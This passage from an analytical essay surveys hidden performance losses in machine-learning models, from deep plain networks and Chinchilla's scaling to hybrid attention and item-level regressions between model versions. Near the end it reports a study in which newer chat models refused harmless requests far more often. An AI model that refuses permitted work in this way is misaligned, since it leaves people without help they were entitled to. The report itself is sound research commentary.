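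*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) examines how best to divide computing power between pretraining and drawing many answers to each question. A small model can produce more answers than a large one with the same computing power, so long pretraining can be worthwhile even if it leaves the model somewhat harder to fine-tune.

### What post-training can weaken

Post-training can make a model worse at things the training does not reward. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice exam questions before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. The average score barely changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%, but scores on individual exams changed much more. The score on a chemistry exam rose from 51.7% to 63.3%, while the score on the writing part of the SAT, an American university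 entrance test, fell from 90.9% to 84.1%.

These figures are weak evidence that GPT-4 lost any ability. The SAT writing scores correspond to 40 and then 37 correct answers out of 44, and a difference of three questions could easily be chance. McKenzie and colleagues found a more consistent pattern when models had to copy text that contains errors. Performance declined more steeply with size in Anthropic's RLHF models and OpenAI's instruction-tuned GPT-3 models, although both companies had trained these models to be helpful to users.

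Post-training can also weaken calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it assigns its answers an 80% probability. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report for the finding that post-training worsens calibration even when accuracy improves. The paper attributes this partly to benchmarks that give zero points for both wrong answers and "I don't know". Guessing therefore never lowers a model's score, and developers who train for the benchmark reward confident guesses.

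This loss is often easy to repair. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that an RLHF model looked badly calibrated, but that dividing the scores behind its probabilities by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. This makes the model less confident without changing how it ranks its answers. In a choice between two options, a confidence of 99% becomes 86%. The paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause damage this method cannot undo.

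Post-training does not have to leave a model poorly calibrated, because it can also reward calibration directly. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the model's own confidence as a training signal and reports better calibration without lower accuracy on mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

### Competition between text, images and speech

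A multimodal model uses the same parameters for several kinds of data, so learning one kind can interfere with learning another. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan et al., 2023) trained models on text, speech, images, code and many pairs of these, then fitted scaling laws that include the interaction between two kinds of data. Training on both kinds leads to a higher loss than expected from training on each alone if the two compete, and a lower loss if they help each other.

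Competition weakened as models and datasets grew. The scaling laws predicted that it would disappear for speech and text in a model with 30 billion parameters and 45 billion training tokens, and the experiment confirmed this. A confirmed prediction is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing results, but this one covers only one pair of modalities at one combination of model and data size.

Multimodal models may improve at different rates on text and images. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that language improves quickly in small models while vision improves more slowly, which creates interference in larger ones. According to *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026), joint training often leaves models relying too heavily on text, at least in designs that use all their parameters for every token. A multimodal model could therefore improve on average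 while its use of images falls behind.

### Why broad averages can still rise

These experiments show that more size, data or training can make a model worse. But most of the declines affect one kind of task, occur in one range of sizes, or disappear with a standard remedy such as early stopping or an example in the prompt, so average scores across many tasks can still rise. Overtraining and poor calibration are hard to notice because they can come from ordinary training choices, and the scores developers usually watch may keep improving.

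## Losses recognised only after a better architecture or recipe

Overtraining goes unnoticed until someone varies the length of pretraining and compares the results. Researchers can make the same kind of comparison across generations of models, by asking how well an old model would have done with a choice that developers found later. If *P*(*c*, *R*) is the performance that choice *c* gives with resources *R*, a developer who chose *a* when *b* was possible has a hidden loss of

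*P*(*b*, *R*) − *P*(*a*, *R*)

The loss can be a foregone gain, where no score drops, or an actual fall from an earlier level. A foregone gain makes progress slower than it could have been, but only a fall interrupts it. The formula also requires both sides to use the same resources, and many published comparisons do not meet that condition.

### Deeper networks that did worse

By 2015 the leading image-recognition networks had 16 to 30 layers, and engineers wanted to add more. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained networks of two depths on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They built each depth in a plain version, which simply stacks layers, and in a version with residual connections. The error rates on separate test photographs were:

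| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The deeper plain network had a higher error than the shallower one even on the training photographs, so overfitting was not the cause. Training for three times as long did not solve the problem. The deeper network could have at least matched the shallower one by copying its 18 layers and letting the other 16 pass their input through unchanged, but the usual training method could not find a solution that good.

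A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes

*y* = *F*(*x*) + *x*

The block can now pass its input through unchanged just by pushing *F* towards zero, which is easier than learning to copy. The connections add no parameters and almost no computation, so this comparison meets the equal-resources condition unusually well.

The fall from 18 to 34 plain layers is only 0.6 points, or 300 of the 50,000 test photographs. The results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, are clearer. A plain network with 110 layers had an error above 60%, while the residual version's was about 6.5%. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) repeated the comparison with simplified networks and ten random starts of each type. Going from 32 to 44 layers made the training error measure 3.5 times as large in plain networks and 1.5 times as large in residual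 ones. Residual connections therefore reduced the problem in these networks without removing it. (The deepest plain network also needed a lower learning rate than the others, which may account for some of the difference.)

In this case, researchers noticed the problem before they had a solution. Two earlier papers had reported that adding layers raised training error, which prompted the search for a new architecture. But nobody could tell how much accuracy the plain design was losing. At 18 layers, it lost almost none. A developer who tried several depths and published only the best plain network would have reported a plateau, with no sign that 34 layers could cut the error by about three points with a better architecture.

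### Undertrained models

BERT, which Google introduced in 2018, learned by filling in hidden words. Within a year, several newer methods had overtaken it. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott et al., 2019) kept BERT's architecture and changed only the training recipe. Trained on roughly the same text, its large model scored 87.3 on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, compared with 81.8 for BERT. With ten times as much text and five times as many training steps, it reached 89.4.

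The first comparison holds the data nearly constant but not the compute. BERT was trained for a million steps with 256 sequences per step, while Liu and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps with about 8,000 per step, which is about three times as many sequences in total. They also used full-length sequences throughout, whereas BERT was trained mostly on shorter ones. Some of the 5.5 points therefore come from the additional compute.

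They did test one choice at equal compute, on the smaller version of BERT. Using batches of 2,000 sequences instead of 256, with proportionally fewer steps, lowered the perplexity (e raised to the loss) on hidden words from 3.99 to 3.68. The probability the model typically gave the right word rose from 25% to 27%, and its accuracy on a test of logical inference rose from 84.7% to 85.2%. Batches of 8,000 improved perplexity less and didn't improve accuracy. So, at equal compute, the original batch size had caused a small loss of performance that had gone unrecognised.

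BERT's developers had also trained it to judge whether two passages came from the same document, and reported that removing this task hurt the model. Liu and colleagues found that removing it did no harm or helped slightly. They suggest that the original test may have removed the task but kept the paired passages designed for it, which would have made training without the task look worse than it was.

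Developers of large language models made a larger and more expensive mistake by following Kaplan and colleagues, who advised using most additional compute to train larger models. With a thousand times the compute, their advice called for a model about 155 times as large but only 6.5 times as much text. In the Chinchilla study, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from more than 400 training runs that both should grow about 32-fold.

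"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" traces part of its disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which developers lower gradually during training. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model and estimated the results of shorter runs from the loss at intermediate points, when the learning rate was still too high for a run of that length. This made short runs look worse than they would have been with a schedule matched to their length. Small compute budgets therefore seemed to need more data than they do, and the need for data seemed to grow too slowly as budgets rose. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, and the relation between compute and loss bends slightly at larger sizes.

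To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench | 54.4% | 65.1% |

By their fitted formula, a well-balanced model could have matched Gopher's loss with roughly a quarter of the compute. Nothing in the public record at the time suggested this inefficiency. Gopher beat GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU by 16 points and exceeded the 57.1% that professional forecasters had expected for June 2022.

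The comparison has some weaknesses. Chinchilla also used a different optimiser, a slightly different tokeniser and a different mix of the same data, and Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two large runs to compare. Chinchilla scored lower than Gopher on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including formal logic and university mathematics, so even a much better recipe may have brought a few regressions.

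In the team's tests, a model trained with the newer AdamW optimiser was behind one trained with Adam for about the first 80% of training but finished clearly ahead, so a developer who stopped the comparison halfway would have kept Adam.

Later work has made the best balance less definite. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites a finding that models need fewer tokens per parameter when the data are better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the familiar figure of 20 tokens per parameter an empirical calibration. The size of a hidden loss also depends on which resources we count. If we include those used to answer users in *R*, Chinchilla itself may have been too large.

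### Older architectures with newer recipes

A new architecture will seem a bigger advance than it is if it is trained with a better recipe than the older model was. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) retrained an unchanged ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, with a modern recipe. The retrained model classified 80.4% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, compared with the 77.2% that He et al. (2015) reported under a somewhat different test procedure. The gain of about three percentage points is more than twice what He et al. gained by going from 50 layers to 152.

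The new recipe needs more computing power, so a developer with a 2015 budget could not have achieved all of the gain. But any new architecture that reached 80% would have appeared better than ResNet-50 when compared with the 2015 figure, even though it was not.

Recurrent networks had a similar history. In *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (2014), the best LSTM (a common type of recurrent network) trained without regularisation had a perplexity of 114.5 on a standard set of English text. Regularised LSTMs reached 82.7 and 78.4, but they were three to seven times as wide, so regularisation probably helped mainly by making larger networks usable. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017) used automatic tuning to compare several architectures, and standard LSTMs beat the newer designs that had supposedly surpassed them. Some of the progress published between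 the two papers therefore reflected differences in tuning.

Architecture can still matter. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The choice between two optimisers, Adam and the older SGD, made about the same difference at every scale. When an architecture's advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did, small experiments underestimate how much is lost by keeping the old one.

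The effect of a recipe also depends on the architecture. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a convolutional network redesigned with ideas from transformers. Its recipe averages the network's weights over the course of training. The researchers switched averaging off while updating the older ResNet step by step, because it severely hurt models with batch normalisation, which ResNets use. *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance* (2022) used a standard recipe that suited every architecture it tested except ConvNeXt, which did substantially worse and needed its original settings.

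There may be no single answer to how much of an improvement came from the architecture. Suppose an old architecture scores 76 with the old recipe and 80 with the new one, while a new architecture scores 74 and 82. Changing both raises the score by six points. If we change the recipe first, the architecture adds two of those points. If we change the architecture first, the score falls by two points and the new recipe then adds eight. The new architecture therefore looks like a step backwards to anyone who tests it only with the old recipe.

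### New architectures that start behind

A new architecture can perform worse than the established one until it has enough data or a suitable training recipe. For example, vision transformers, which apply the transformer to images, initially did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet alone, but did better when trained on far larger datasets.

The main candidates in language modelling are replacements for full attention, in which a transformer compares each token with every earlier one. The computation required for full attention grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention and state-space models such as Mamba compress the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. A sliding window covers only the most recent tokens, and sparse attention selects a limited number of earlier passages.

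*Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) notes that purely linear models, with their fixed-size memory, may lose some ability to retrieve information from far back in a text, and that hybrids reduce this problem by keeping full attention in some layers. Mamba and two similar designs, Hyena and RWKV, have stayed below 15 billion parameters and have shown little ability with long texts outside artificial tasks, according to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026). Larger models such as Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Kimi K3 are hybrids. Developers have thus mostly avoided an initial drop in capability by adding the new design to the old one instead of replacing it.

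Theory gives some reason to expect losses from more efficient attention. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that adding an enormous number of linear layers does little to make up for missing full-attention layers. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) studies questions with several steps, such as finding someone's mother and then her birthplace. It proves that a hybrid block that looks up only a few earlier tokens needs memory that grows at least as fast as the square root of the input's size. The paper proposes allowing several lookups in a row, but a block with *m* lookups has the same difficulty with *m* + 1 steps. These results concern hard cases and simplified networks, so they help locate possible losses but don't predict their size in a commercial model.

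The Chinese developer MiniMax found such a loss in practice. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MiniMax-Text-01, released in January 2025, used seven layers of linear attention for each layer of full attention. The hybrid appeared as good as full attention on the benchmarks developers then relied on, but MiniMax (2025) wrote that the model had clear deficits in multi-step reasoning at a larger scale. The company devised a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but could not tell whether the match would hold at still larger scales or whether other weaknesses remained. MiniMax-M1, released in June 2025, had the same mix of layers, but the company switched to full attention for M2.

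MiniMax also tried converting M2 into a sliding-window hybrid. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives the results. The last three rows show models after fine-tuning.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
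| Translation learned from the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Customer service, telecoms | 32.5 | 21.0 |

A developer who checked only the first three rows would have concluded that the cheaper design did not reduce performance. Scores on the two customer-service tests move in opposite directions, and the report gives no uncertainty for either. Individual agent results therefore deserve less weight than the consistent losses on long texts.

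These results may overstate how much sliding windows hurt performance. MiniMax added them to a model that had already begun training with full attention, and its analysis suggested that the patterns for retrieving distant information form early and hardly change afterwards. A model trained with sliding windows from the start might have adapted better.

In June 2026 MiniMax abandoned full attention again. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu et al., 2026) describes a design that gives every block of 128 tokens a quick relevance score and then applies ordinary attention to only 16 blocks. Each group of attention heads therefore attends closely to at most 2,048 tokens, or about 0.2% of a million-token text. In a 109-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens, the design performed on par with the usual form of full attention and cut attention compute by a factor of 28 at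 a length of a million tokens. MiniMax has released a model, M3, that uses it. The company had also thought its first hybrid matched full attention, so independent tests on long, many-step tasks would be more convincing than another match on standard benchmarks.

Other recent comparisons favour hybrids. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) is closely comparable to the open model Olmo 3 7B, except that it replaces the sliding-window layers with a form of linear attention. It reached the same MMLU score with 49% fewer training tokens, and the finished base model was better in every broad area tested. By that measure, Olmo 3 had an unrecognised loss equal to about half its training data. The result shows that linear layers can beat sliding windows, which had done badly in MiniMax's tests, but it is weaker evidence that they can beat full attention.

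*Distill-then-Replace* (2026) converted layers of existing models to linear attention and searched for the best hybrid for each task. In 132 of 162 combinations of model, task and type of linear attention, the best hybrid matched or beat the original. Because the best hybrid could differ from task to task, these results do not show that any single hybrid avoids losses on all of them.

### What made the losses visible

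These cases contradict the idea that a loss becomes visible only after a new architecture arrives.

| Model or design | Loss | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Deep plain networks | Higher error with more layers | A shallower network of the same design |
| BERT | 5.5 points on SQuAD 2.0, partly from less compute | The same architecture with a new recipe |
| Gopher | 7.6 points on MMLU | A smaller transformer with more data |
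| ResNet-50 as trained in 2015 | About 3 points on ImageNet, partly from less compute | The same architecture with a new recipe |
| MiniMax's first hybrid | Weaker many-step reasoning | Larger scale and harder tests |
| Olmo 3 | About half its training tokens | A new hybrid architecture |

Only the last loss became visible through a newer architecture. With MiniMax's hybrid, the new design had the loss and the older one served as the comparison. The examples still support the claim that researchers need something to compare a model with, whether a new architecture, an old one, or the same one with different training.

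The cases also give little support to the slow-start reading, which holds that public scores drop when developers switch architectures. MiniMax's first hybrid had a deficit, but not on the usual public benchmarks. MiniMax later returned to full attention and did not switch again until it had a design that matched full attention in the company's own tests. Waiting in this way prevents public dips but may also delay a better design. MiniMax points out that the software for linear and sparse attention is less mature than for full attention, so a new design can lose a practical comparison even if it would win with equally good tools.

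### Why missing comparisons matter

The true hidden loss of a choice *a* is the gap to the best possible choice:

max *P*(*c*, *R*) − *P*(*a*, *R*)

where the maximum covers every possible *c*, including those nobody has invented. Researchers can calculate it only for choices that somebody has tried. Adding another choice can raise the maximum but never lower it, so the known loss is a lower bound on the true one. If nobody has tried an alternative, the lower bound is zero, which doesn't mean that the loss is zero.

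The lower bound on old models' losses keeps rising as recipes improve. Patel and Han's small models needed about 1/44 as much compute with the newer designs and data as with those of 2019. Judged by the newer standard, a 2019 recipe wasted about 98% of its compute at that scale. Today's models almost certainly have hidden losses likewise, but nobody can say how large they are.

This makes the hindsight reading easy to confirm. As long as developers keep finding better methods, every earlier model will turn out to have had a hidden loss, even if each release was better than the last. Such forgone gains are compatible with both steady gains and exponential growth. Cases in which a change made models worse than an already available option give the interruption hypothesis more support. The deep plain networks and MiniMax's first hybrid are such cases, but neither is known to have lowered the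 frontier series.

The lower bound also holds only for true performance, and published scores contain noise. Suppose a team tries ten new designs that are all exactly as good as the old one. If chance alone decides the ranking, the probability that one of the ten comes first is 10/11, or 91%. If the team publishes only that result, the old design will wrongly appear to have had a hidden loss. Repeating the winning comparison with new random starts and new test questions would usually expose the mistake.

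Unequal tuning has the same effect, since a team has more reason to tune its own method than its rival's. Before RoBERTa, a newer method called XLNet led BERT by 6.0 points on SQuAD 2.0 with the same data. RoBERTa reduced the lead to 0.5 points, though with about three times as many training sequences as XLNet used. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the competing methods might also have improved with more tuning, so their result does not show which method is best.

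Laboratories usually have little reason to report that a new architecture performed worse, so early deficits look rarer than they are. MiniMax first described its failed sliding-window experiments because it had accidentally left their code in M2's public release, and people asked why the finished model did not use it.

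## Item-by-item comparisons of successive model versions

Outsiders can look for hidden losses in a commercial model, which they can't retrain, by giving two successive versions the same questions and comparing the answers one by one. These comparisons usually find questions that the older version answered correctly and the newer one gets wrong, even when the update raises the average score. Some of these losses are due to chance, and some depend on how the tester scores the answers.

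### Telling a loss from noise

Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly and its successor answers 78%. If each model had its own random set of questions, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance, would be

√( (0.80 · 0.20 + 0.78 · 0.22) / 1,000 ) = 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. The fall is only 1.1 standard errors, and two equally good models would often differ by that much.

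But both models answered the same questions. Questions that both got right, or both got wrong, don't help to decide which model is better. Let *b* be the number of questions that only the old model got right and *c* the number that only the new one got right. If the models are equally good, each of these questions is as likely to be a loss as a gain, and the fall measured in standard errors is

(*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

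If the successor lost 5% of the questions and gained 3%, then *b* is 50, *c* is 30 and the result is 2.2. This comparison is McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. The same two-point fall can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many answers changed:

| Questions lost | Questions gained | Standard errors | Probability of at least that many losses by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 4.5 | 1 in a million |
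| 50 | 30 | 2.2 | 1.7% |
| 120 | 100 | 1.3 | 10% |

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied a one-sided version of the test to copies of open models compressed by storing numbers with less precision, which saves memory and time. They estimate that treating the original and compressed models' scores as independent typically overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2, so testers dismiss real losses as noise.

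The researchers also reran an unchanged model, Meta's Llama-3.1 8B. Even with random sampling switched off, repeating the same command changed whether the answer was right on 1.3% of questions, and using different software or hardware changed this on up to 2.8%. Tiny rounding differences are enough to change a long answer. The test correctly classified all of these changes as noise.

The smallest loss they detected was 0.3 points, on about 20,000 questions. The evidence for it is weaker than a single test at the 5% level would provide, because they ran three versions of the test and flagged a model if any of them gave a p-value below 5%. The lowest of the three here was 2.5%. Larger losses were much clearer, and a fall of 0.6 points in another copy of the same model had a p-value of about 1 in 75,000.

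A new model version changes far more answers than compression does, so testers need more questions to detect a fall of the same size. From the formula that Kübler and colleagues give for the test's sensitivity, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a fall is about

*N* = 6.2 · *p* / δ²

where *p* is the share of questions on which the two models differ and δ is the fall. If 15% of answers change, a two-point fall requires about 2,300 questions. A benchmark of 500 questions would often miss any fall smaller than about four points.

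Even when a drop in score is too large to be chance, the cause may be something other than the model. One compressed copy of a larger Llama model lost 39 points. The loss was much smaller when the researchers spot-checked the copy in other software, so they suspect a bug in the program that originally ran it.

### Repeated runs on the same question

McNemar's test compares averages. To find out whether a model has become worse at a particular question, testers have to ask it many times. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) asked four open models 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, ten times each. The average score rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to 3. But Llama 3.1 was reliably worse than its predecessor on between 10% and 14% of the questions (the paper's counts differ), and Qwen 3 on 12.7%. Llama got worse in physics and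 Qwen in law.

The Llama count probably includes many false alarms. Cacioli used the same margin of error for every question, which counts a change of two answers in ten as reliable. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least two correct answers about half the time, even if the model hasn't changed.

Among the questions where Qwen's results changed, the median change was nine answers out of ten, which sampling noise would almost never cause. This is better evidence than the shuffle test, in which randomly shuffling the version labels produced as many losses as the real update. The reported numbers fit a shuffle that moves all ten answers to a question together, which tests whether losses outnumber gains, not whether they exceed noise.

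### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

The most careful study of commercial models is Xu and Wu's *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), which compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol is the most powerful of the three GPT-5.6 variants that OpenAI released broadly in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Xu and Wu asked each model each of 900 questions 50 times, for a total of 135,000 answers, and kept every setting the same except the model's name.

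The questions came from SuperGPQA (500 on graduate-level knowledge), the hard part of Omni-MATH (100 olympiad problems) and IFBench (300 prompts with precise instructions). Xu and Wu chose these three after screening eleven benchmarks, because the models got many of the questions right only some of the time. Easier benchmarks would therefore probably show fewer changes.

They called a change reliable if it passed two tests. The success rate on a question had to move by at least 20 percentage points, and the difference between the two sets of 50 answers had to be statistically significant. With 500 questions and a 5% threshold, up to 25 could pass the second test by chance, so they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit false discoveries. It ranks the *m* questions by p-value (the probability of so large a difference if nothing had changed). It then finds the largest *k* for which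 the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most

0.05 · *k* / *m*

and accepts only the first *k* changes. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted changes should then be false.

To check the whole method, they pooled the 100 answers to each question, assigned them to the two versions at random and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. This permutation null shows what the results would look like if the versions did not differ. In at least 95% of the shuffles, no question passed.

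| Update | Benchmark | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
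| 5.4 to Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every update reliably improved performance on some questions and reliably worsened it on others. Even where the average score rose, performance fell on 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions. The largest average gain, 7.3 points in mathematics, came with losses on 6.0% of the questions. The 8.3% figure was for instruction following, where the average gain was much smaller.

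Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5 on two of the three averages. In mathematics it fell by 4.1 points. Each model gave 5,000 answers, so random variation between runs could explain about one point at most, and the drop is real for these problems. It is less certain that Sol is worse at olympiad mathematics in general. It did worse on 15 problems and better on nine, and if gains and losses were equally likely, at least 15 losses in 24 would occur about 15% of the time. In instruction following, it did worse on 40 items and better on 20, and a split with at least that many losses would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

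Sol was reliably worse than GPT-5.5 on 15% of the math problems but reliably worse than GPT-5.4 on only 5%. Most of these losses therefore probably reversed gains that GPT-5.5 had made over GPT-5.4.

A general cut in reasoning doesn't explain either fall, because Sol wrote about as much as GPT-5.5 on the mathematics problems and 48% more on the instruction prompts. Such a cut seemed plausible because Axios quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that Sol is 54% more token-efficient on coding tasks.

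The decline in instruction following almost disappears under IFBench's loose score, which ignores certain superficial differences in format. Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on the strict score but only 0.04 points below on the loose one. Out of 15,000 answers, formatting failures rose from 771 to 1,352, while other wrong answers barely changed (4,528 to 4,534). Sol was therefore about as good as its predecessor for someone reading the answers, but worse for a program that accepts only the exact format.

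Xu and Wu also checked what a single run would have shown by drawing one of the 50 answers at random for each question and model. Only 87 of the 202 reliable losses across the nine comparisons appeared as a change from a right answer to a wrong one. There were 175 such changes in total, and half of them were on questions without a reliable loss, including eight questions that had reliably improved. Comparing single runs is therefore a poor way to identify which abilities a model has lost, even when the totals are about right.

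### The same update on office work

A second study, Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* (2026), found that Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 on a different set of tasks. These were 711 simulated business tasks, such as updating a customer's records according to company policy. Each task ran five times, and the model passed only if it left the database in exactly the right state. At medium reasoning effort, Sol's success rate was 62.0%, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.5, a fall of 3.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.7). At a higher effort setting, the fall was 4.0 points.

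The losses were largest on tasks that other models usually managed. Toloka's staff reviewed the tasks on which results had changed most and found that about two thirds of the failures involved a wrong value or an extra action, such as opening the same support ticket twice. Failures to find the right information were rare. Sol may therefore have kept the skills the work requires but become worse at stopping when the work was done.

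Toloka runs a commercial ranking of models, so it has an interest in showing that public benchmarks are not enough. But it published its checks, and the drop remained under other scoring rules and when any one of the six business areas was left out. Six areas are too few to show that the result extends to other kinds of work. Toloka tested GPT-5.5 in April and May and Sol in July, so it can't rule out that the service behind an unchanged model name changed between tests.

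Such a fall seems unusual. On the same tasks, all eleven other updates within a model family raised the average. Sol also beat GPT-5.5 on seven of the eight public tests of AI agents that Toloka compared. Together, the two studies are good evidence that one release regressed on particular kinds of work, but not in overall capability.

### Declines that depend on the prompt

Companies also use language models to grade other systems, and a grading method that worked with one version may not work with the next. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked successive models to rate from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage is to a search query, then compared the ratings with human ones. They used two fixed prompts. One asks directly for a rating. The other has the model check the passage against a list of questions, and the results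 are converted into a rating.

The percentage of ratings that exactly matched the human ones on the 2019 test set was:

| Update | Direct prompt | Question-list prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 55.8 to 35.6 | 39.0 to 45.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 58.1 to 42.8 | 47.9 to 15.2 |
| Qwen 3 to Qwen 3.5 | 42.8 to 36.1 | 15.2 to 56.4 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23.0 to 35.9 | 14.1 to 31.1 |

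These changes are much too large to be noise. When the researchers repeated the direct and question-list ratings with Gemini models, agreement varied by less than 0.1 points. Only Llama improved with both prompts. GPT-5 mini was a far worse judge than its predecessor with one prompt but a better judge with the other. Qwen 3.5 recovered completely with the question list but got even worse with the direct prompt.

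Yu and colleagues report losses of 28.0% for GPT-5 mini under the direct prompt. This must be a share of all ratings, because exact agreement fell by about 21 points, so the model got wrong nearly half of the ratings its predecessor had got right. But the correlation with the human ratings fell only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the 2019 set, and hardly at all on the 2020 set, so GPT-5 mini still ranked the passages almost as well as its predecessor. It had mainly moved the boundaries between the grades, and a tester could probably recover much of the loss by rewriting the prompt or adjusting the boundaries.

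The researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash classify why newer Gemini models misrated items that older ones had rated correctly. With the question-list prompt, it classified 18% of these errors as cases where the model's reasoning was sound but its final number contradicted that reasoning. This breakdown is tentative because Gemini 3.8 Flash is one of the models under study and people checked only 50 of its classifications.

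### More false claims and more refusals

A new version of a model can also differ in how often it answers. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reported that o3 gave false answers to 33% of the questions on PersonQA, a test of facts about people, compared with 16% for the older o1. But o3 also gave more correct answers, 59% compared with 47%. If all these figures are shares of the full set of questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 left 8%. Of the questions they answered, o1 got about 75% right and o3 about 64%.

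o3 gives more correct answers than o1 (59 versus 47) but also more false ones (33 versus 16). Whether this is a regression depends on how much harm a false answer does. If it does as much harm as a correct answer does good, o1 scores 47 − 16 = 31 and o3 scores 59 − 33 = 26. If it does half as much harm, o3 leads by 42.5 to 39. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would show just the 12-point gain.

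The rise in false claims did not last. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the reasoning version of GPT-5 made 65% fewer factual errors per claim than o3 on prompts typical of ChatGPT use. Those prompts differ from PersonQA, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the increase came from how OpenAI trained o3 and was not inevitable for reasoning models.

Newer models can also become too cautious. *When Better Means Less* (2026) compared OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest with two chat models from the GPT-5 series. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.0% to 17.7%, while benchmark scores did not differ significantly and the newer models kept better track of long conversations. The paper is a self-published preprint that tested refusals with only 60 questions. When AI judges applied a stricter definition, the rates were much higher, rising from 15.2% to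 42.8%, so the finding that refusals increased is more reliable than the size of the increase.

### Predicting which answers will be lost

If users could predict which answers an update will spoil, they could keep the old model for those cases. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They ran each question once per model and recorded what share of the old model's correct answers the new one got wrong:

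| Benchmark | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.6% | 23.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 5.2% | 55.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 24.7% | 29.3% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 29.4% | 47.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10.4% | 25.4% |
| MBPP (programming) | 10.1% | 14.0% |

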